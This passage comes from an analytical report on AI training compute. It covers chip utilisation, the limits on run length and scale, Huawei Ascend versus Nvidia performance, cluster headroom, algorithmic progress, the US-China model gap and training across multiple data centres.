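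The two runs on thousands of chips fell well short of 40% utilization. The only runs to exceed it were of Neurograf models on four chips, and even there the smallest model reached just 12% because each step contained too little arithmetic to keep the chips busy. Assuming 40% is reasonable for an upper limit but generous for a forecast, especially for a sparse model.

MFU also leaves out the time when the run has stopped. Reflection's engineers track this separately as "goodput", the share of elapsed time spent on steps that ended up in the finished model. Goodput was 77% over Beam's 21.9 days of main training, so the utilisation to put in the formula is about 18% × 77% = 14%. The model's size gives a similar answer. Beam has 23.4 billion active parameters and trained on 23.8 trillion tokens:

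6 × 23.4 × 10^9 × 23.8 × 10^12 = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

At their peak of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s each, 6,144 chips could have done 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP in that time, so the overall utilisation was 13%. Reflection used 64 of the 72 chips in each rack for the job and kept the rest mainly as spares. Counting every chip in the building would lower the utilisation to about 11%.

The peak FLOP/s used to calculate MFU also varies between sources. Blablová and Rahman list 2,500 teraFLOP/s for the B300, while Reflection's engineers use 2,250. Using the higher figure lowers Beam's steady MFU from 21% to 19%. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026), a study of training on a Huawei system, infers a peak of about 353 teraFLOP/s per chip from the training logs, while Blablová and Rahman's table lists 376 for the Ascend 910B and 752 for the 910C. It helps to check which peak each developer used before comparing their MFU figures.

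### What lowers utilisation

**Communication.** Chips that share a job must keep exchanging results, and they wait when data arrives late. In Beam's cluster, a chip could send data to others in its rack about 18 times as fast as to chips in other racks. The delays are worse for sparse models, because tokens must travel to the chips that hold the right sub-networks. Huawei's engineers raised Pangu's MFU from 18.9% on about 4,000 chips to 30.0% on about 6,000, partly by moving more of this traffic inside each server and doing calculations while data was in transit.

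Some idle time arises because developers often split a model's layers into stages on different chips, and the last stage must wait until the first results reach it. If a batch passes through p stages in m pieces, the idle share is (p − 1) ÷ (p − 1 + m). Pangu had 16 stages, and its reported idle share of 19% fits 64 pieces (15 ÷ 79). Giving each stage two separate groups of layers doubles the effective number of pieces, which cuts the idle share to 15 ÷ 143, or 10.5%, the same figure that Huawei's team reports.

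**Memory.** A chip needs data from its own memory as well as from other chips. An H100 can multiply 8-bit numbers about 300 times in the time it takes to read one byte, so it has to wait for data when it multiplies matrices smaller than roughly 900 by 900. If memory is too small to hold the intermediate results, developers discard them and recalculate them later, which keeps the chips busy but doesn't count towards MFU. Reflection avoided this recalculation in Beam's main training but needed it for later work on long texts.

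Beam's main training run stopped and recovered 103 times, about once every five hours. The median stop lasted 9.7 minutes, but the run then took another 34 minutes to get back to 90% of its normal speed. In 19 cases it crashed again before fully recovering. Better fault detection and other fixes raised goodput to 92% for the last fifth of the run.

This problem gets worse as clusters grow. Colossus 2 had about 440,000 chips in August, 72 times as many as Beam used. If failures rose in proportion, a run on the whole cluster would stop every four minutes, too often to ever finish restarting. Training at that scale is possible only if the rest of the cluster can keep running when a part fails.

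Small software faults can waste a significant share of a cluster's compute. Reflection's engineers made each training step 10% faster by replacing one routine that had been crowding out communication. In *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) at China Telecom and Huawei found that a power-saving feature on Ascend chips misclassified the model's many short operations as idle time and lowered the clock speed during training. Changing the firmware increased throughput by 25–30% on 4,096 chips, recovering a loss that satellite images and chip specifications would not have revealed.

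### How long a run can last

A cluster could train one model for years, but the result would be worse than that of a shorter run that started later on better chips with better methods. Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run* models a developer who has a fixed deadline and must choose when to start. Each month of waiting shortens the run but improves the technology available at the start. If the technology improves at a continuous annual rate g, the best run length is 1/g years.

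With hardware progress alone, the limit is long. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, a LessWrong post that tests the model against real runs, takes g as 0.281 and gets 42.6 months. Progress in methods shortens this a great deal. Epoch AI now estimates that the compute available for a given price grows 1.35-fold a year and that better algorithms add a factor of 3. Adding the two continuous rates gives:

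g = ln 1.35 + ln 3 = 0.30 + 1.10 = 1.40

1 ÷ 1.40 = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months

Epoch AI's confidence interval for the best training run length is 6.1 to 14.2 months, mostly because the pace of algorithmic progress is uncertain. If algorithms improved by a factor of 6 a year instead of 3, the best length would be under six months. A country that couldn't buy better chips would still gain from new methods, so its best length would rise only to about 11 months.

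The LessWrong post challenges the idea that developers choose the length of their runs this way. One respondent concedes that they mostly weigh the gains they see during training against the disadvantages of releasing late, but expects a limit of about a year to hold while progress stays this fast. The respondent's view is more convincing. The limit is economic, so a government could ignore it, but it would use years of cluster time to train an outdated model.

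If the largest runs keep getting 1.4 times longer each year, Epoch AI expects them to reach the limit around May 2027. On that trend, the largest runs at the end of 2026 would last about seven months. Developers outside the very top finish much sooner. Beam's main training, for example, took three weeks, followed by about four weeks of reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and learns from scores. An assumption of 100 days is therefore well within the range of developers' actual runs, and 262 days is a sensible maximum.

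### Why adding chips eventually stops helping

A developer short of time can add chips, but only up to a point. The model must update its weights after each batch of text before processing the next, so the developer can only divide the work within a batch among chips. Using more chips efficiently therefore requires larger batches.

Increasing the batch size has diminishing returns. Each batch gives an estimate of how the weights should change, and once that estimate is accurate, adding more text barely improves it. In a common approximation, the progress from one step is the maximum possible progress divided by (1 + n/b), where b is the batch size and n depends on how noisy the estimates are. When b equals n, a step makes half the maximum progress. Doubling the batch from there doubles the computation per step but increases the progress by only a third.

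Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, estimated how large a training run can get before moving data between and within chips lowers utilisation. They simulated three-month runs on H100s and searched for the fastest way to divide each run among the chips. Utilisation fell below 80% of what a single chip can sustain at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP for dense models and 7 × 10^28 FLOP for sparse ones. In larger runs, the chips spend more of their time waiting for data, so doubling their number makes the run only 1.6 or 1.7 times as fast.

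Far above this is a limit that no number of chips can overcome. Even a tiny multiplication takes about 9 microseconds once the delay in contacting other chips is included. A model with 100 blocks of layers needs at least 400 of them in sequence for each batch, which takes 3.6 milliseconds. Three months therefore has room for about 2.2 billion batches. With 4 million tokens in each, the model sees 8.8 × 10^15 tokens. By the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for 4.4 × 10^14 parameters:

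6 × 4.4 × 10^14 × 8.8 × 10^15 ≈ 2 × 10^31 FLOP

Both limits depend heavily on how fast batch size can grow with compute. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that a run with 1,000 times as much compute can use batches about three times as large. The Chinese developer DeepSeek had found growth closer to tenfold. At that rate, utilisation would start to fall at 3 × 10^33 FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph thought this rather optimistic, since many of DeepSeek's models had trained on more data than the usual rule recommends.

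Colossus 2's ceiling of 5.0 × 10^27 FLOP is already a quarter of the lower limit. The largest data centre has been growing 3.3-fold a year, and at that rate a site could reach the limit in early 2028. Since the study, the number of chips joined by the fastest links has risen from 8 to 72, which should raise the limit. But Reflection's chips are more than twice as fast as the H100s that the study simulated, while the links between its racks still carry 400 gigabits per second for each chip, which should lower it.

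Beam achieved only 21% MFU in a run thousands of times smaller than the supposed limit, which suggests the simulation is also optimistic at smaller scales. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that chips never fail and that a sparse model spreads its tokens evenly, but neither is true in practice. For most countries, these practical losses matter far more than the limits on scale. Horinger's ceiling is about 70 times below the point where adding chips becomes inefficient.

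### Chips that train more slowly than their peak suggests

The formula gives the same result for any two clusters with equal peak FLOP/s and training time, but some chips use less of their peak in training. One is AMD's MI300X, which has a higher peak than the H100 but weaker software, as Pilz and colleagues noted. Blablová and Rahman list its 16-bit peak as 1,307 teraFLOP/s, compared with 989 for the H100, and give it more than twice the memory and almost the same speed between chips. An MI300X needs only 76% of the H100's utilisation to match its training speed, so an MI300X at about 30% utilisation would match an H100 at 40%. For an AMD cluster with no measured utilisation, the analyst should calculate the largest possible training run at several utilisation rates instead of assuming 40%.

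Huawei's Ascend chips have a similar problem. Their software, CANN, came out twelve years after Nvidia's CUDA, and developers often describe it as unstable and poorly documented. According to Blablová and Rahman, DeepSeek found in tests that the Ascend 910C reached about 60% of an H100's performance. They take this as 60% of the H100's theoretical peak, which would be 593 teraFLOP/s, or about 80% of the 910C's own peak. If DeepSeek meant 60% of the speed an H100 reaches in practice, the figure would be about 435 teraFLOP/s, or 58% of the 910C's peak.

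#### Large training runs on Ascend

Over 90% of the 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 in Epoch AI's data used Western chips. In July 2025, Blablová and Rahman wrote that all of Huawei's disclosed training runs had used only several thousand chips. Pangu Ultra MoE was the best documented of these, and its 30% MFU remains the usual reference point for Ascend chips. Huawei reported this figure itself, but it is at least consistent with the reported throughput per chip, which rose by the same factor of 1.6 as MFU.

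Larger runs followed. By December 2025, China Telecom had trained a model with over a trillion parameters on 8,192 Ascend chips. Liu and colleagues describe the run's utilisation as high but give no number. In June 2026, the food delivery company Meituan announced LongCat-2.0, a sparse model with 1.6 trillion parameters that it said it had trained on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators.

*The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) checked whether this was plausible. LongCat has about 48 billion active parameters and trained on 35 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP. Meituan didn't name the chip, but said it had less memory than Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H800. That rules out the 910C and suggests the older 910B or a similar chip. At 30% MFU, and allowing for lost time, the run would have taken about 33 days.

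The claim is credible, but it provides little evidence about efficiency, because Meituan disclosed neither the utilisation nor the failure rate, and Cunningham took the 30% figure from Pangu. If the chips were 910Bs, all 50,000 together had the peak speed of only about 19,000 H100s, less than a quarter of Horinger's peak speed.

Other claims are weaker:

- **GLM-Image.** Z.ai (also called Zhipu) said in January 2026 that it had trained this image model entirely on Ascend. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Debuts First Major Model Trained Fully on Huawei's AI Chip* calls it China's first fully domestically trained model. It wasn't, since iFLYTEK had reported a language model trained on Chinese hardware two years earlier. An image model also shows little about training a large language model.

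- **GLM-5.** Hugging Face's *GLM-5* credits Reuters with the claim that Z.ai trained this 744-billion-parameter language model entirely on Ascend. At 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP, it would be one of the largest such runs. Sceptics point out that Z.ai had loudly publicised GLM-Image and had every reason to do the same here. The claim needs a statement from the company with chip counts before anyone relies on it.

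- **DeepSeek's models.** DeepSeek reportedly failed to complete a single successful run for its R2 model on Ascend in 2025, even with help from Huawei's engineers. Ascend chips did some of the training for V4 in 2026, according to a Reuters report that Cunningham cites, but it is unclear which stage. In July, *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) described fine-tuning the smaller version of V4 on 128 of the 910C chips without a failed step. As Tom's Hardware notes of this project, adjusting a finished model doesn't show that the chips can train one from scratch.

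#### How large the Ascend penalty is

Cunningham estimates that a GB300 does eight to ten times as much training work as an Ascend 910C, although its peak FLOP/s is only about three times as high. If that is right, Horinger can do only about a third as much training work as a cluster of new Nvidia chips with the same peak.

The measured runs don't support such a large penalty. At Beam's 21%, a GB300 delivers about 470 teraFLOP/s while it is running, and a 910C that matched Pangu's 30% would deliver about 225, a ratio of only two. Cunningham's ratio comes from a model. In one of his examples, 50,000 GB300s finish a run of 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP in five days, which requires nearly half of their peak speed around the clock, almost four times what Reflection achieved. Beam was Reflection's first open-weight model, so more experienced developers may well do better on the same chips. The true penalty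 probably lies between these extremes, and a single factor for every Ascend cluster would imply more precision than the evidence supports.

For Horinger, values closer to the evidence should replace the 40% in the formula. Cunningham assumes that a large Ascend run makes progress for 40–75% of the time. Combined with Pangu's 30% MFU, this gives an overall utilisation of 12–22% and a 100-day ceiling of 0.9 to 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, about a third to a half of the first estimate. The American figure needs the same correction. At Beam's overall utilisation of 13%, the cluster of 1.1 million H100-equivalents would reach 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, still about eight to fourteen times Horinger's ceiling.

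## Testing whether the fastest cluster is the real limit

From 2019 to 2025, the largest company-owned clusters consistently had about ten times the peak speed that the largest training runs needed. Pilz and colleagues calculated the speed each run needed by dividing its estimated training compute by the length of the run and by an assumed utilisation of 40%. They then compared this with the speed of the largest company-owned clusters when training started.

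The speed needed for the largest runs grew 3.4-fold a year, while the clusters' speed grew 3.0-fold. At those rates the headroom would halve in about five and a half years, but the difference between the rates isn't statistically significant (p = 0.18).

Two assumptions, about utilisation and number format, probably make the headroom look larger than it was. If overall utilisation were 13%, as in Reflection's Beam run, each training run would have needed a cluster three times as fast, leaving only about threefold headroom. Pilz and colleagues also used each cluster's fastest rate at 32, 16 or 8 bits, because the data on models don't record the number format. If the developer trained in 16 bits on H100s, using the 8-bit rate doubles the apparent headroom. Making both corrections would leave headroom of a factor of 1.6, though 13% is probably low for an experienced laboratory.

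The figure could be too high or too low, because the data may be missing the fastest cluster, the largest run, or both. The run and the cluster being compared may also belong to different companies, so a particular developer may have had much less room for a larger run than the industry as a whole.

A rough version of the test for 2025 gives a similar answer. The largest runs likely passed 10^26 FLOP that year. Over 100 days at 40% utilisation, a run of that size needs:

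10^26 ÷ (0.40 × 8.64 × 10^6) = 2.9 × 10^19 FLOP/s

That is about 29,000 H100s at 16 bits. The largest known site had 470,000 H100-equivalents by December 2025, or 16 times as many. If the largest run actually used 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the ratio falls to about five.

OpenAI used to increase training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered GPT model, but GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won’t*, growth in training compute slowed while companies kept adding compute, so training runs now use a smaller share of what is available. Epoch AI expects training compute to return to its earlier trend, in which case that share may rise again.

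### What laboratories do with the rest

Most of the remaining compute is used for other work. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates how much three companies spent on the final training of the models they released. Its figures for total research spending at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai come from stock market filings.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share on final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
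|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | Oct 2024 – Sept 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data (training examples that other models generate) and models that the companies never released. The estimates are rough because Denain and Wu had to assume a utilisation and a price per chip hour. MiniMax's share also drops to 12.2% if its Hailuo video models are excluded. Denain and Wu measured spending instead of FLOP, and experiments leave chips idle between jobs more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending.

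Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) divides OpenAI's 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and running models for users. If final training runs still took about a tenth of the research half, they used about 5% of the company's compute.

Reinforcement learning adds to the demand for compute, but much of it doesn't need one large cluster. Cunningham explains that most of the time in reinforcement learning now goes to generating possible answers, which separate copies of a model can do independently. Reinforcement learning can also improve a model a great deal. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had a capability score of 127, with its reasoning model o3, which scored 149. The two models predicted text about equally well after pretraining, the long first stage of training, and much of the later gain came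 from reinforcement learning.

Some owners also rent part of their capacity to competitors. SpaceX's customers include Anthropic and Google, so a run that filled Colossus 2 would displace other companies' work as well as SpaceXAI's own. Any developer could clear a cluster for a few weeks, but it would have to pause experiments or serve fewer users. A company could use the tenfold headroom if a single run mattered enough to justify that.

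### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, is a well-known example of a strong model from a small cluster. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, a figure that Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, cite as the pretraining total, though it also includes the short later stages. On 2,048 chips, this comes to:

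2,788,000 ÷ 2,048 = 1,361 hours, or 57 days

The H800 has the same peak speed as the H100 but slower links between chips. The cluster therefore had about 2,000 H100-equivalents, 1% of Colossus's total in March 2025, and would have barely qualified for Pilz and colleagues' dataset.

Those 57 days cover only the final training of one model. They leave out the earlier research, the trial runs and any failed attempts, as well as the reinforcement learning for R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek released a month later. If final training took the same share of DeepSeek's research compute as at the three companies above, the whole programme would have used 12 to 29 million chip hours, or 8 to 19 months on the same 2,048 chips. A government that sized a national cluster from the 57 days alone would have enough compute to repeat the final training, but too little for the research needed to develop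 such a model.

### How much capability a FLOP buys

Algorithmic progress lets a fixed cluster train better models each year by reducing the compute needed for a given capability. If that compute falls threefold a year, a model that takes 9 × 10^26 FLOP to train in 2026 would take 10^26 FLOP in 2028.

Estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of 3 to 4 times a year, including one from *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025). Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10 times a year once post-training (everything after pretraining) is included, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50. The data are poor because companies rarely disclose training compute. Many of the statistical models also assume that all laboratories have equally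 good methods at any given time, and one critic calculates that correcting this could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times slower.

For a country that is behind, the relevant rate is how fast the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability falls. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the models that reached each capability level with the least compute, and estimates that the requirement falls by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. Some of this fall may depend on other developers' compute, because a model trained with little compute can learn from the outputs of one trained with much more.

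Better data seems to matter more than better model designs. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of each year's public datasets and published methods from 2019 to 2025. Newer data improved compute efficiency 12-fold and newer methods 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, they come to about 44-fold in six years, or only 1.9-fold a year. However, the largest run used 10^19 FLOP, and none included post-training.

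The size of the runs may explain part of the difference. In one study that Epoch AI describes, replacing an older design, the LSTM, with a modern transformer (the design behind current language models) cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives a factor of more than 20,000, but that is far beyond the scale of the experiments. If some improvements work better at larger scales, countries with larger clusters gain more from the same discovery.

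#### OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published rare internal measurements of pretraining loss in Pachocki (2026), *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, and lower values are better. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the data for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

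Algorithmic progress didn't necessarily become seven times faster, because loss also falls when a developer uses more compute. Working out the exchange rate therefore requires knowing each model's training compute. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a more ordinary explanation: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of research at once and used compute that it already had. This is an outsider's reconstruction, but it fits the evidence of headroom. A company with plenty of headroom can raise its training compute much faster than it builds clusters, at least for a while.

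Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's pretraining loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. The models improved a great deal in that time, so most of the gains must have come from later stages of training. Changes in how the models divide text into tokens may have distorted the loss curve, and OpenAI acknowledges that the sample of code is small. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, adds that loss leaves out reinforcement learning altogether. An analyst who used pretraining loss to judge what a cluster can achieve would therefore miss the gains from reinforcement learning.

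### China's clusters and models

Chinese models are closer to American ones than we would expect if a country's fastest cluster decided how good its models were. In June 2026, the largest known American site had about nine times the capacity of the largest in China. Prabhakar and colleagues cite independent assessments from mid-2026 that put the leading Chinese models only about three to eight months behind the strongest closed American ones.

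Algorithmic progress allows a direct comparison of the two gaps. If each country's largest run is proportional to its largest cluster, and both countries use equally good methods, the expected delay in years is:

delay = ln(ratio of cluster sizes) ÷ ln(annual rate of algorithmic progress)

| Algorithmic progress per year | Delay for a 9-fold gap (June 2026) | Delay for a 3.8-fold gap (December 2025) |
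|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 24 months | 15 months |
| 10 times | 11 months | 7 months |
| 50 times | 7 months | 4 months |

The December column is the better comparison, because developers had to use hardware that existed months earlier to train the models on sale in mid-2026. Colossus 2 did not reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents until 15 June. At Epoch AI's best guess of 10 times a year, the December gap predicts a delay of seven months, which is within the observed range. At 3 times a year, it predicts a delay about twice as long as the longest observed.

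So the cluster gap and the model gap are compatible, but this only weakly supports the measure. Epoch AI's range for algorithmic progress is so wide that the model gap predicted from the December cluster gap could be anywhere from 4 to 23 months. Several other factors may also explain some of the Chinese models' success.

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, probably didn't need China's largest cluster. Cunningham estimates that its pretraining took 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, though he had to assume that it used as much training text as another Chinese model. At 12–22% utilisation, VNET's campus at Ulanqab could do five to ten times that much computation in 100 days. The upper end matches the headroom Pilz and colleagues found for the leading companies.

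However, Moonshot may not have had access to a cluster that large. DeepSeek's founder reportedly told investors that the company had been allocated roughly 16,000 Huawei chips, which he compared to 4,000 of Nvidia's recent B-series chips. That is about 9,000 H100-equivalents, or 7% of VNET's estimated capacity. DeepSeek also has Nvidia chips, but the figure suggests that the country's largest cluster may be a poor measure of its best developers' computing resources.

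**Efficiency.** Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token, so its training took about a twenty-seventh of the compute that a dense model of the same size would need. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* suggests that a shortage of compute also gives developers a reason to try risky ideas that could save a lot of it. But American laboratories can adopt the methods that Chinese developers publish, so efficiency is a better explanation of how a modest cluster can train a strong model than of why the gap between the countries is small.

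**Distillation.** A developer can train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which greatly reduces the compute required. DistilBERT kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute. Anthropic has said that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its model Claude. Denain and Wu note that this is consistent with MiniMax's relatively high spending on final runs, since a company that learns from others needs fewer experiments of its own. Z.ai doesn't fit this pattern, and three companies are too few to establish whether it holds. Distillation only works after someone else has trained the stronger model, so it helps a follower stay close more than it helps it take the lead.

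The largest known sites in China seem to use Huawei chips, but the country's best models may well come from smaller or undiscovered Nvidia clusters. ByteDance and Tencent planned to keep their Nvidia chips for training and use Huawei's for running models. Blablová and Rahman estimate that roughly one million Nvidia chips were legally delivered to China in 2024, five times Huawei's reported production of the Ascend 910B that year. Chinese companies can also train on chips outside the country, such as those that ByteDance arranged to use in Malaysia.

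The measured AI gap between the US and China depends heavily on the benchmark, and some benchmarks hide it. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate of 6% for June, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year. By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-run newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3%. Neither percentage can be converted into months or FLOP.

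A joint British and American government test of hacking ability found a much larger gap. The test used 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in browsers. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program, while the most capable closed models did so on about 20 of the 41 tasks. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and the strongest closed models did so in six or seven.

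The overall score comes from a single benchmark, and the evaluators turned off some safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability. Even so, a model that looks a few months behind on general tests can be much further behind on a difficult practical task.

Unused headroom has the best numerical support of these explanations, and the hacking test is good evidence that general benchmarks understate the gap. The effects of distillation and foreign chips are much harder to measure, because measuring them would require knowing what each company trained on and where.

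### Why total compute may matter more

If final runs take only about a tenth of research compute, a laboratory's total capacity may affect its progress more than its largest cluster does. Developers use experiments to find out which ideas are worth using in a large run. A laboratory with more compute can try more ideas and check whether they still work at larger scales. Epoch AI considers this one of the main advantages such laboratories keep over more inventive competitors.

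Differences among American companies support this view. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 1,743,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, nearly four times the capacity of the largest known site at the time. SpaceXAI probably used the least of the five laboratories in the data, at 615,000, yet it now has the world's largest site. Anthropic used about 1.2 million and owns very little of its hardware, but *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, by Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, uses Anthropic's Claude Fable as an example of the best American models.

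Total compute also determines how many people can use a model and how long it can work on each problem. Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the recent progress on benchmarks depended on more expensive models, and that the price of running the best ones rose 3- to 18-fold a year. A country could have a cluster large enough to train such a model and still lack the total compute to offer it widely.

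National totals are also a flawed measure, because they include much compute that isn't used for frontier models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's share of the world's AI compute at only 10–15% at the end of 2025. The gap between American and Chinese models can't show whether national totals or largest clusters are the better measure, because the two imply similar delays. The United States had nearly five times China's total AI compute in 2025, which implies a delay of about eight months if algorithmic progress is 10 times a year, while the largest clusters in December implied a delay of seven months.

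In countries with much smaller machines, the largest cluster can limit frontier training. At 20% utilisation, a run using as much compute as Cunningham estimates for Kimi K3 would take about one day on the whole of Colossus 2, 11 days at VNET, 43 days at Sines in Portugal and 257 days on Britain's Isambard-AI. If Sines also had to host all the experiments, and the final run used the same share of total compute as at the three companies that Denain and Wu studied, the whole programme would take 6 to 15 months.

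## Checking whether several sites can train as one

If distant clusters can share a training run, the largest run a country can host depends on the combined speed of the connected sites, not just the fastest one. This could change which company leads in China. Huawei's sites at Horinger and Wuhu together have an estimated 134,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than VNET's campus. But there is no public evidence that Huawei trains models across the two sites, so an analyst can't assume they work as one cluster.

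### How developers split a run

The simplest way to divide a training run between sites is data parallelism, in which each site holds a full copy of the model and trains it on different data. For each batch, a site processes a share of the text in proportion to its speed and calculates how the weights should change. The sites then exchange and combine these proposed changes (gradients) and all make the same update, so the copies stay identical. Within each site, engineers also divide the model among the chips.

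Data parallelism suits distant sites because they exchange results only once per batch, whereas chips that split the work of a single layer must exchange results many times per batch.

### Bandwidth

An update contains one value for every parameter. For a model with a trillion parameters and 16-bit values, each exchange therefore sends about 16 terabits in each direction:

10^12 parameters × 16 bits = 1.6 × 10^13 bits

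1.6 × 10^13 bits ÷ 10^13 bits per second = 1.6 seconds on a 10-terabit link

Whether 1.6 seconds is acceptable depends on how long a training step takes. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million. That is about 235,000 steps over 57 days, or 21 seconds per step. The model has 671 billion parameters, so an exchange over the same link would take 1.07 seconds, or 5% of a step. Two small clusters could therefore have shared this run with little slowdown.

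With ten times as many chips, each step would take about 2 seconds, but the exchange would still take 1.07 seconds. A link that is fast enough for two small clusters can therefore be much too slow for two large ones. Larger batches would lengthen the steps again, but they bring diminishing returns.

Existing links vary enormously in speed. The table takes its internet and undersea cable speeds from Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, the speed of WhiteFiber's commercial link from WEKA's *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026), and the speed of Microsoft's link from *Multicluster training*, a reference page that quotes Microsoft's Scott Guthrie.

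| Link | Speed (bits per second) | Time to send 16 terabits |
|---|---|---|
| Business internet connection | 10 billion | 27 minutes |
| WhiteFiber Continuum | 136 trillion | 0.12 seconds |
| MAREA transatlantic cable | 200 trillion | 0.08 seconds |
| Microsoft's AI network | Up to 400 trillion | 0.04 seconds |

Microsoft's figure may describe the whole network instead of the connection between any two sites. However, the delay to training can be shorter than these times, because a site can start sending the first part of an update while it is calculating the rest.

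Epoch AI also modelled a much larger run, in which 23 data centres near gas power plants in the eastern United States share a 10-gigawatt run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP. They train a model with 72 trillion parameters, and each training step takes about 5 seconds. To keep each exchange between sites under 5% of that time, neighbouring sites would need links of 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of the MAREA cable. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the $90 billion needed to build the data centres.

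The weakest part of this estimate is the batch size of 1.1 billion tokens, 17 times DeepSeek-V3's. If developers could only use batches half as large, each step would take half as long and the links would need more than twice the capacity. But even a network that cost several times as much would be a small part of the budget.

### Delay over distance

Adding fibre lets sites send more data per second, but it doesn't make the signal travel faster. The signal takes about 5 microseconds per kilometre, so the 4,800 km network in Epoch AI's scenario has a delay of 24 milliseconds. Switching equipment adds only about 28 microseconds at each site. WhiteFiber's two linked sites are 83 km apart, which implies a round trip of 0.83 milliseconds, close to the 0.9 milliseconds that WEKA reports.

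With one exchange every few seconds, the delay between two sites in the same country hardly matters. It would matter a lot if the sites split each layer's calculations between them. A model with 100 blocks of layers has 400 sequential multiplications, so waiting 5 milliseconds for each would add 2 seconds to every batch.

### What companies have done

Google trained Gemini 1.0, announced in December 2023, at multiple sites. According to *Multicluster training*, Google grouped its chips into "superpods" of 4,096, each holding one copy of the model, and used data parallelism between them. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* notes that the number of sites and the distances between them are unclear. OpenAI has confirmed using several clusters for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025.

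Nvidia has published one of the few measurements of how much distance slows training. Its engineers trained a model with 340 billion parameters on about 3,000 chips, first in one data centre and then across two that were roughly 1,000 km apart. The split run kept over 96% of the single-site speed. Distance alone therefore doesn't necessarily make training impractical, but a cluster with a hundred times as many chips would have much shorter steps unless it used larger batches, leaving less time to exchange data between sites. Nvidia sells networking equipment, so it has an interest in a good result.

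#### Microsoft's Fairwater sites

In November 2025, Microsoft announced that it had connected its Fairwater data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which are about 700 miles (1,100 km) apart according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, general manager Alistair Speirs describes "a network of sites supporting that one job", and the company says it needed to spread out to find enough land and power. It had laid or bought 120,000 miles of fibre for the network.

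Microsoft doesn't name any model that it or OpenAI has trained across both sites. The Wisconsin site may not have been running at the time, since Epoch AI forecast that month that its first phase would open in March 2026. Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, said of training across regions that "nobody's really run into that problem yet".

Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) also describes using the network to move different jobs, such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, between sites to keep the chips busy. A fast link would be useful for that even if no single run ever used both sites, so the link doesn't prove that a shared run took place.

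#### Newer links

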